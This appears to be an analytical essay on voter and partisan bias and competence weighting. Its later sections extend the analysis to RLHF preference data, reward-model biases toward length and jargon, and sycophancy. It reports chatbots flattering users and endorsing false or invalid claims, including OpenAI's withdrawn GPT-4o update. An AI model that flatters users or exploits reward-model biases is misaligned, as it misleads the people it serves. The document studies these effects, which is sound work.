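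A gap can also appear when both parties know the same facts. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. People rated identical figures 5 to 10 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the question mentioned the opposing party. They could see the numbers, so at least part of the difference came from how they judged what counts as an improvement.

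### An election with false news

In *Fake News, Voter Overconfidence, and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, Kartal and Tyran (2020) ran an experiment without parties. Participants took a quiz of maths and logic puzzles but were not told how well they had done. Each person then saw a private clue about which of two options was better for everybody. The clue was right for people whose quiz scores were in the top third of their session and wrong for everyone else. Participants then voted for one of the options or abstained.

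In a session of 15, for example, five people would receive the right clue and ten the wrong one. If everyone followed their clues, the worse option would win 10 votes to 5. But if six of the ten misinformed people doubted their clues and abstained, the better option would win 5 to 4.

Too few participants had such doubts. They overestimated their rank on the quiz and voted too often, and the worse option won every time. In a control phase, Kartal and Tyran told people how reliable their clues were. Turnout was then moderate, and the groups chose well.

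This is evidence of sincere false belief, since nobody stood to gain from the worse option and there was no party to support. The harm came from voters' false beliefs about their own competence. Kartal and Tyran suggest that people may overrate their competence because thinking well of oneself is pleasant, which would fit Caplan's premise that people enjoy some false beliefs. But they also rewarded participants for estimating their rank accurately, and substantial overconfidence remained.

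Two-thirds of the voters were misinformed by design, so the experiment shows how badly an election can go when people trust a shared falsehood, but not how often real voters are in that position. In Kartal and Tyran's model, overconfidence does little harm when most news is accurate, because even the less competent voters are then usually right.

### Small stakes and partisan questions

Two dollars is far more than the hundredth of a cent at stake in the earlier example of a single vote, so people could easily keep a false belief in an election that they would drop for $2. They might also keep a belief when offered $2 but drop it if their savings depended on it. In the 2012 experiment, the partisan gap was 56 percent smaller than in the control group when a correct answer earned 10 cents and 80 percent smaller when it earned $1, although the difference between these two reductions was only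 marginally significant.

Several of the voting experiments used students in classrooms, who may not treat a small donation the way other voters treat a tax. Many of the survey experiments recruited people online, but online recruitment seems to matter less, because incentives had similar effects on Mechanical Turk and in nationally representative samples.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Most of the paid surveys asked about facts that make one party look good and the other look bad, and measured the distance between the parties' answers. Such errors partly cancel in an evenly divided electorate, but Caplan's argument depends on errors that both parties share. If both parties put unemployment at 20 percent when it is 5, the partisan gap is zero. Across the 44 studies, the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers to each question had a correlation of 0.81, even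 though researchers had chosen most of the questions because they suspected partisan bias. Much of that agreement presumably reflects knowledge, but shared mistakes would also contribute to it.

The same test would be hard to run on beliefs about tariffs or immigration, because researchers would probably have to score answers against the consensus of economists. People who distrust economists could then earn the money by reporting what economists think, without believing it.

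## Whether better-informed people are less biased

When more and less competent people err in the same direction, competence weighting reduces bias only if the more competent are less biased. Suppose half of the public is well informed, and the uninformed half overestimates a tariff's benefit to each household by $100. If the informed half overestimates it by $20, the average error is $60, and counting informed people's estimates three times reduces it to $40. If the informed half is also $100 too high, the average error is $100 with or without the extra weight. If the informed half is $140 too high, the extra weight raises the average error from $120 to $130.

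### Accuracy without politics

Informed people give better answers to many factual questions. In the 1996 survey, the more educated members of the public gave answers closer to those of the economists. Some evidence of this kind is circular, because a high score on a test of political facts just means that someone knows those facts. Doing well on a problem one has never seen is stronger evidence.

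In 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults such a problem for *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Some participants saw the results of an invented skin cream trial and had to say whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse. The groups with and without the cream differed in size, so participants had to compare proportions, and the raw counts suggested the wrong answer. The researchers also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Most people with low or middling scores got the problem wrong, but 75 percent of the top tenth got it right.

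A person can make fewer mistakes and still become more biased. Suppose a woman gets 40 of 100 political questions wrong, and half of her mistakes favor her own party and half favor the other. After years of following the news, she gets only 20 wrong, but all 20 mistakes favor her own party.

### The same numbers about guns

Other participants saw the same figures presented as a study of laws against carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates this with a version in which crime increased in 223 cities with gun control and decreased in 75. In cities without it, crime increased in 107 and decreased in 21. Crime therefore increased in 75 percent of the cities with gun control and 84 percent of those without it, so gun control was associated with less crime. A hasty reader concludes that gun control increases crime, because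 223 is much larger than 107.

When a table seems at first to show that gun control fails, a supporter of gun control has a reason to check it, and she can find the right answer if she is numerate. An opponent can accept the first impression even if he is numerate too. Half of the gun tables had their headings swapped, which gave opponents the reason to check instead. Numeracy improved accuracy mainly when the right answer suited a participant's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth of participants read the gun tables correctly.

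Kahan and colleagues argue that people protect their standing in the groups they belong to. A voter who is wrong about guns loses nothing by it, because her opinion won't change the law, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them. Caplan also argues that voters lose nothing by being wrong. But pressure to agree with friends would produce errors that divide rival groups, whereas Caplan's case against the miracle of aggregation depends on errors that most voters share.

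The result became famous, but the top tenth of this sample was only about 110 people, or fewer than 30 for each of the four tables, even before they are divided by politics. Ballarini and Sloman soon tried to repeat it, and reported in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* that people favoured answers that suited them, but the most numerate did not do so more than others. Kahan objected that their sample differed from his in size and in its range of numeracy and ideology, in an email that the statistician Andrew Gelman reproduced in the blog post *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018). His objection was fair, because a sample with few highly numerate people cannot show how such people reason.

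Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed a test to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, by the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics.

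On gun control, the difference was in the opposite direction. A congenial answer raised accuracy by 19 points in the less numerate half and by 2 points in the more numerate half, though numeracy's influence on this effect was not statistically significant. The combined result for all five topics is stronger evidence, because only about 470 people would have seen each topic, somewhat fewer than saw the gun tables in the original experiment.

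Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier success by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. These totals depend partly on how success is defined. They list a study of 746 Western Europeans, by a team that included Tintarev, as a failure. But that team reported that it had reproduced the effect, although the most numerate participants were no more polarised than the rest. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people judged two invented studies more even-handedly, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how far they favoured their own side.

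Numeracy probably makes people more accurate without making them much more or less partisan. If Stagnaro and colleagues had given numerate participants more weight, the share of wrong answers would have fallen, but the 9-point advantage for congenial answers would have remained.

### What partisans get wrong

Bartels gives two examples of partisan error from outside the laboratory. In 1988, a majority of strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse during Ronald Reagan's eight years as president, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. In 1996, a majority of Republicans said that the federal deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels writes that such mistakes are often most common among people who are otherwise well informed about politics. This is plausible, because people have to follow politics to know which answer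 helps their party. But he gives no figures for the well informed, so his examples are better evidence that partisans make mistakes than that knowledge makes them more likely to.

In experiments published in 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent more effort attacking the others, and those who knew most about politics were among the most prone to this. Psychologists call this tendency to reason towards a preferred conclusion "motivated reasoning". The review *From political to democratic sophistication* cites several other studies that found it among the politically knowledgeable. It adds that scientific curiosity, mixed feelings about an issue and a wish to be a good citizen can counteract it.

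Extra scrutiny is not always a sign of bias, though. Someone who has read ten sound studies that reach one conclusion should look harder at an eleventh that reaches the opposite. Better-informed people have more such reasons to be sceptical, and an outside observer may find it hard to tell justified scepticism from party loyalty.

Large partisan gaps in factual knowledge are also uncommon. In *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, Roush and Sood (2022) collected 187 factual questions relevant to party politics from 47 surveys between 1986 and 2016. They compared the share of correct answers in each party, expecting a party's supporters to do better when the truth reflected well on their side. The average gap was 6.5 points and the median was 4.6. On 28 percent of the questions, the gap was in the opposite direction to what they expected.

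They also found that gaps were six to seven points larger when the answer options were vague, such as "got worse" and "stayed about the same". Partisans who know the same figures can interpret these options differently. The American National Election Studies ask many such questions, and Bartels used them in the research that made partisan gaps well known. Vague options explain his two examples less well. A nine-point fall in inflation is too large for anyone who knew about it to call it an increase.

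Roush and Sood compared whole parties rather than their best-informed members, so they did not test whether knowledge makes partisan error worse. Two parties can also share a large error even when the gap between them is small. On average, only about 42 percent of each party's supporters answered correctly. On the 1996 deficit question, 39 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans knew that the deficit had fallen. This is a clear partisan gap, but most Democrats also missed a fact that reflected well on their own president.

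In the newest study, *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked 1,359 people in Germany whether 20 statements about climate and energy or migration and crime were true. The correct answer suited the left on half of the statements (for example, the Arctic's summer ice was about a third larger in 1980) and the right on the other half (for example, building an electric car takes more energy than building a petrol one). The researchers counted people as biased if they did much better on one half than on the other.

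The strength of this bias was almost uncorrelated with education (0.01) and weakly correlated with political knowledge (0.15). People who knew more were slightly more biased, but knowledge accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation.

### Reasoning alone and in groups

Most of these studies test people thinking alone. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2022), in *Analytical Democratic Theory*, object that this is the wrong setting for judging human reasoning. Brennan had cited work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber for the claim that reasoning evolved to win arguments, not to find the truth. Mercier and his co-authors reply that he misread it. People do favour their own side, but they also recognise good arguments from the other side and partly change their minds in response.

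If that is right, biased people can correct each other. An opponent of gun control who stopped at the number 223 might accept the comparison of percentages once a supporter showed it to him. Neither needs to be impartial, as long as each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

Farrell and colleagues also think that pessimists exaggerate the pressure to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, some people went along with an obviously wrong answer that others in the room had given, but almost nobody did so when they could answer privately. General knowledge tests can also miss what people know about subjects that matter to them. A farmer who cannot name the chief justice may know a great deal about farm subsidies, though he may also have a financial interest in them.

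This is a good reply to the view that individual bias makes democracy hopeless, but Farrell and colleagues do not claim that discussion always works. They criticise optimists, including Landemore, for assuming that what helps a jury of twelve will help much larger groups, and propose research into which kinds of group reason well. In a national election, many voters never have a long argument with a well-informed opponent. The reply also gives little support to competence weighting. A knowledgeable partisan is useful in a discussion because others can answer her, but extra votes would increase her influence whether or not anyone had answered her.

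### Who passes a knowledge test

Even a test that picked out less biased people would change the make-up of the electorate. Caplan notes that his results from the 1996 survey parallel findings in political science that men and educated people score higher on tests of political knowledge, other things being equal, while income has only a minor effect of its own. But a test used to weight votes would not hold education constant, so richer people, who tend to have more of it, would still gain influence. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter documented in the 1990s that black Americans scored lower than white Americans on average.

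People who meet a higher standard of knowledge are even less representative of the public. Among the economists in the 1996 survey, 0.5 percent were black, compared with 8 percent of the public sample. Few people propose letting only economists vote, but the example shows how unrepresentative an expert electorate can be.

Suppose that 60 percent of citizens rent their homes and 40 percent own them. Seventy percent of renters and 30 percent of owners want a new protection for tenants, and every citizen understands it perfectly. Support is 54 percent. Now suppose that only citizens who pass a test may vote, and that 30 percent of renters and 60 percent of owners pass. Owners become a majority of the electorate and support falls to 47 percent, so the test reverses the result even though there were no mistakes to correct.

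Supporters of weighting can answer that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, and the 1996 survey found that rich and poor had similar economic beliefs. That would make the skew less harmful, but well-meaning owners may still not know what it is like to face eviction. A fairer scheme would apply the weights within each group and keep the group's total share of the vote fixed, as simulated electorates do when they use informed renters to stand in for other renters, but someone would have to decide which groups to recognize.

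Jeffery Mondak and Mary Anderson argued in 2004 that much of the measured gap in political knowledge between men and women arises because men are more likely than women to guess instead of saying they don't know.

### Different questions, different effects

Competence is most likely to reduce bias when no group has a stake in the answer and people err because the problem is difficult. The skin cream problem is one example. Kahan and colleagues believe that most factual questions are like this, and note that Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

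On ordinary partisan questions, competence seems to make little difference to bias. Numerate people read the political tables more accurately but still favoured their own side, and educated Germans were no more even-handed than others.

More knowledge can go with more disagreement on a few issues that have become markers of group identity. According to *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, liberals and conservatives differ most over climate change, evolution and stem cells among people who tend to think things through. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy on attitudes* reports a similar pattern for immigration but does not test its cause. One possible cause is motivated reasoning. Another is that reflective people rely more on what they already believe, and the two sides have learned different things.

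Two sides can disagree more even when one of them is closer to the truth. On climate change, reflective liberals are closer to the scientific consensus than other liberals, while reflective conservatives are further from it than other conservatives. The effect of weighting on the average therefore depends on how many reflective liberals and reflective conservatives receive the extra weight.

Stolp and colleagues' results suggest that this can be hard to predict. Their participants leaned slightly left on climate and more clearly right on migration and crime, and more educated participants were somewhat further left on both subjects. If the statements favouring each side were equally hard, giving educated people more weight would have reduced the group's bias on migration and crime but increased it on climate.

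## Random and shared errors in AI preference data

A reward model learns to score responses from raters' choices, usually between two responses to the same prompt. Developers commonly link the scores to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

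Suppose 80 percent of careful raters would prefer A, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39. If half of all raters click at random, A's share falls to 65 percent and its lead to 0.62. Given enough judgments, A still scores higher, so random clicks shrink its lead without reversing it. The judgments can cover different pairs, because a reward model learns from features that many responses share.

Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer, and 60 percent of raters choose the longer one. The reward model scores it 0.41 higher, as if it were better. A million more judgments from similar raters would only make that figure more precise. If these raters' preference for correct answers raises a response's score by 0.3, a long wrong answer will outscore a short correct one.

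### Length, lists and jargon

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work from 2024 which found that raters in preference datasets tend to choose longer responses, and also found that training can greatly amplify a slight lean. The lean in the data can be very slight. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the two responses in most pairs were similar in length.

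Longer responses may also be better, so these averages don't show that raters like length for its own sake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate style from quality. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them wordier, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested each feature on 100 questions. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and of chatbots acting as judges.

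The models chose the list-like version 89.5 percent of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a feature, such as padding or jargon (average correlation −0.12), while the reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

This may have come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two responses used a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Those responses may have been better in other ways, since someone who knows medicine is likely to use medical terms and also to give sounder advice. But a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves, which gives it a bias that its raters don't have.

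Jargon is only a rough measure of a confident tone, because an answer can sound confident in plain words. An older experiment with persuasive falsehoods comes closer to testing whether people reward answers that merely sound right.

### Agreement with the user

That experiment comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which first drew wide attention to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users when they shouldn't. For each of 266 misconceptions, the study paired a convincing response that endorsed it with one that explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so a wish to hear their own opinions repeated can't fully explain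 their errors.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. No feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but raters also favoured truthful responses.

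Later studies have found a more uneven pattern. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked whether raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claims were valid and how far each response endorsed them. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human judges 92 percent of the time. The researchers then took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response endorsed the user more than the other response did and subtracted the percentage in which it endorsed the user less.

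| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's data came from crowdworkers playing the role of users. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote on responses that usually come from two different models. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. In all three datasets, the preferred response was most often neither more nor less agreeable than the other.

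Some of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for being right, since a response should endorse a valid claim. Even so, if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters who care only about truth will mostly choose agreeable responses, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn to favour agreement in general. But a preference for being right can't explain the +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Voters there seem to have rewarded unwarranted agreement, while raters in Community Alignment slightly penalised it, so a leaning shared by one group of raters need not appear in another.

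### How training amplifies a small lean

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training against a reward model makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Its idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the response's score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

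Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained chatbot agrees 20 percent of the time, and suppose every response that agrees scores 0.5 higher than every response that corrects the user. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 29 percent, and β = 4 raises it to 65 percent. If the untrained chatbot never agreed, training would leave the rate at zero.

In practice, scores vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones. When β is small, agreement increases if the agreeing responses have the higher average score. When β is large, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose one in ten agreeing responses scores 3 and the rest score 0, while every correcting response scores 0.5. The agreeing responses average 0.3, so agreement becomes less common when β is small. But with β = 1, the average of e^r is 2.9 for agreeing responses and 1.6 for correcting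 ones, so agreement becomes more common.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses the agreeing one, then average over all pairs. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing responses have the higher average score whenever this average is positive.

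The average log-odds of preferring agreement can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer agreement on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent do on the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Raters choose agreement 54 percent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, because the near-unanimous rejection on the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences on the other nine.

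They also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several responses to each question and chose the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the others. Optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy where the reward model favours correction.

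This experiment supports the mechanism, but the formulas assume unlimited preference data and perfect training, so they can't predict how sycophantic a particular chatbot will become. The change is also hard to measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares successive versions of models from three training pipelines, starting with base models that have not yet learned to act as assistants. Only 15 to 48 percent of the base models' responses were coherent and relevant, compared with over 90 percent for most later versions, so differences in raw sycophancy rates partly reflect how well each model can produce a coherent, relevant answer.

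Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of responses that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making those responses more common. This requires software that can reliably detect such responses, and the researchers have not tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

### Users as raters and the GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the lean towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because someone with a false belief is likely to prefer a response that agrees with it. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts, fits this idea. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data gave almost the same result on valid factual claims.

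*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that are also relevant to this suspicion, with 1,604 participants split about evenly between them. In one, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants who got sycophantic responses rated their quality about 9 percent higher than other participants rated non-sycophantic ones. The increase was the same whether or not the dispute was their own, which gives the suspicion little support. Those who discussed their own conflict with a sycophantic chatbot also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

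By then, OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic model. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to reverse the update because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more cautious. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes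 favour agreeable responses.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that user ratings caused the problem. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without them, which would have shown how much they mattered. Still, the case fits the idea that adding more ratings doesn't remove a bias that users share. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to go ahead partly because of their reactions. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem.

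### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions might also cause a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain, such as from reading many distressing conversations, may start to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

Suppose raters make a fifth of all judgments under such strain, which raises the probability that they choose the more comforting response from 0.50 to 0.65. The overall probability is then 0.53. Collecting more labels would not remove the extra 0.03 as long as the same share came from strained raters, even if the raters worked independently, because strain biases the average judgment. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.53 gives comforting responses a lead of 0.12. With β = 10 in Shapira and colleagues' formula, a chatbot that had been equally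 likely to give either response would give the comforting one 77 percent of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any such shift. They propose a hypothesis and an audit to test it, and the figures in their example are illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and little is known about those who compare chatbot responses.

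The most direct test would check whether a rater's choices change with exposure to distressing material, but only the companies hold the records this requires. Outsiders could test whether chatbots offer unusually strong validation in conversations about loss or loneliness but not in ordinary ones. Even if they do, a company may have designed its chatbot that way. Measuring agreement among raters would not reveal the problem either, because raters who shifted together would still agree.

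### Raters who contradict themselves

Random error in preference data is easiest to see when the same person judges the same thing twice, as in Converse's repeated interviews. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure for similar prompts was 36 percent, though some of those prompts differed in ways that could justify different ratings.

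One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They called 57 percent of them non-attitudes, borrowing Converse's term, and 32 percent "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can look balanced one day and evasive the next. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges a person could plausibly have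 a preference about.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so they did not just add noise around the same average. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency.

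A simpler explanation may be that random ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50. If careful raters place most prompts well above 50, careless raters will look lenient even without a lenient bias. The scale's upper limit can also produce the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, random answers can change a majority verdict that depends on a cutoff, much as they can distort a poll.

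Inconsistent raters would be hard to screen out in advance, because demographic traits, political views and psychological measures hardly predicted who they were. The researchers leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. Both datasets use numerical ratings, and people may be more consistent when they only have to choose between two responses.

### Mistakes and differences in values

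A rater's choice can be counted as an error if he would have chosen differently with complete information, which is the test Miller used for votes. By this test, a rater makes an error if he prefers a persuasive falsehood because he couldn't look up the facts, but not if he prefers a brief answer when most people want more detail.

The recorded choices alone don't distinguish these cases. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose a detailed response because they want detail, and 40 percent choose a brief one because they want brevity. The reward model gives the detailed response a lead of 0.41, the same lead it would give if everybody wanted detail but 80 percent of raters clicked at random. A chatbot that always gave detailed answers would disappoint 40 percent of people in the first situation and nobody in the second.

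Asking the same raters again would separate random errors from shared ones, because people who click at random often contradict themselves. But repetition can't separate a shared mistake from a shared value, since both can produce consistent answers. Raters may also consistently disagree about what they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Clearer instructions would fix that, while treating the disagreement as noise would average answers to two different questions. To identify factual mistakes, a developer could show raters reliable evidence and see which choices they change, as researchers have done with voters.

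Many leanings in preference data reflect both mistakes and tastes. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects people's judgments of chatbots, notes that many of these effects reflect how people judge in general rather than annotation errors. The preference for longer responses is an example. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study of two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods made the models worse at predicting people's choices and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

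Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty. A response that endorses a false medical claim is wrong regardless of the user's feelings, but one that acknowledges someone's grief is not necessarily wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference for agreement on contested moral claims in all three datasets. Fact-checking cannot establish whether those raters were mistaken, because that depends on whether a chatbot should support or challenge a user's moral view when informed people disagree.

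## When weighting raters by competence corrects bias and when it amplifies it

A developer training a reward model can count the judgments of more trusted raters several times. Whether this competence weighting reduces bias depends on which way each group of raters errs.

Suppose 70 general raters and 30 specialists score a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. A group's bias is the average number of points by which it overrates long answers, compared with the scores its members would give if they had complete information. Let bL be the general raters' bias, bH the specialists' bias, and w the specialists' share of the total weight. The weighted average then has a bias of

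B = w × bH + (1 − w) × bL

A small increase in w changes B by bH − bL times the increase, so the overall bias shrinks only if bH − bL has the opposite sign to B. If the raters as a whole overrate long answers, giving specialists more weight helps only if they overrate long answers less than general raters do. This depends on which way specialists' mistakes lean on average, not on how often they make them.

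With equal weights, w is 0.30. If each specialist counts double, w rises to 60/130, or 0.46.

| General raters' bias | Specialists' bias | Overall bias with equal weights | Overall bias if specialists count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

If neither group is biased, the weights affect only the precision of the average. Suppose every rater's noise is independent and typically one point in size. Doubling the specialists' weight then raises the variance of the average by 12 percent, because the average depends more on the 30 specialists. If the general raters' noise is typically two points and the specialists' is still one, doubling lowers the variance by 24 percent. Doubling improves precision only if the variance of the general raters' noise is more than about 1.4 times the specialists'.

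When only the general raters are biased, doubling the specialists' weight removes less than a quarter of the overall bias. Even counting each specialist ten times would leave a bias of 0.09. If both groups have the same bias, changing their weights doesn't change the overall bias.

In the last row, general raters slightly underrate long answers and specialists overrate them. With equal weights, the two biases partly cancel. Doubling the specialists' weight doubles the overall bias, while reducing their share of the weight to one-seventh would bring it to zero.

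Giving specialists more weight can also overcorrect a bias. If general raters overrate long answers by 0.5 and specialists underrate them by 0.2, increasing the specialists' weight reduces the bias until they hold 71 percent of the total. Beyond that point, the average rating for long answers is too low.

The same arithmetic applies to percentages when raters choose between two responses, but random clicks then pull the result towards 50 percent. If 80 percent of careful raters prefer a response but half of the general raters click at random, the response gets 69.5 percent of the votes. Doubling the specialists' weight raises that to 71.9 percent, which is closer to 80, so weighting can help even when nobody leans towards the wrong response.

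### Experts and crowdworkers

Experts can be less biased than ordinary raters on one question and more biased on another. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared how experts and crowdworkers judged answers of different lengths, some of which contained factual errors, and converted their judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On accuracy, the crowdworkers' judgments produced a rating of 963 for short, correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. The 8-point gap means they would prefer the correct answer only about 51 percent of the time. Experts were much better at finding the errors, though they missed some.

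When rating helpfulness, both groups favoured longer answers, but the experts did so more strongly. Giving experts more weight would therefore have improved the accuracy ratings while strengthening the preference for length in the helpfulness ratings. That stronger preference is a bias only if the extra length wasn't useful, and the experts may have noticed useful details that crowdworkers overlooked. Neither group was good at noticing spelling or grammar mistakes, so favouring experts would have done little to improve judgments of language.

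Specialists can also notice things that most users miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied about 9,000 responses by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made its responses more soothing. But the friend more often endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist more often suggested another way of seeing the situation.

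Lay raters found the responses about equally helpful. When the researchers asked them to spot endorsement directly, their majority vote caught only 60 percent of the cases that two clinically trained raters both identified, although it correctly cleared 86 percent of the responses without endorsement. Preference data from lay raters would therefore do little to train a reward model to penalise endorsement. The 60 percent figure excludes cases on which the clinically trained raters disagreed, and the study did not test whether endorsement harmed anyone.

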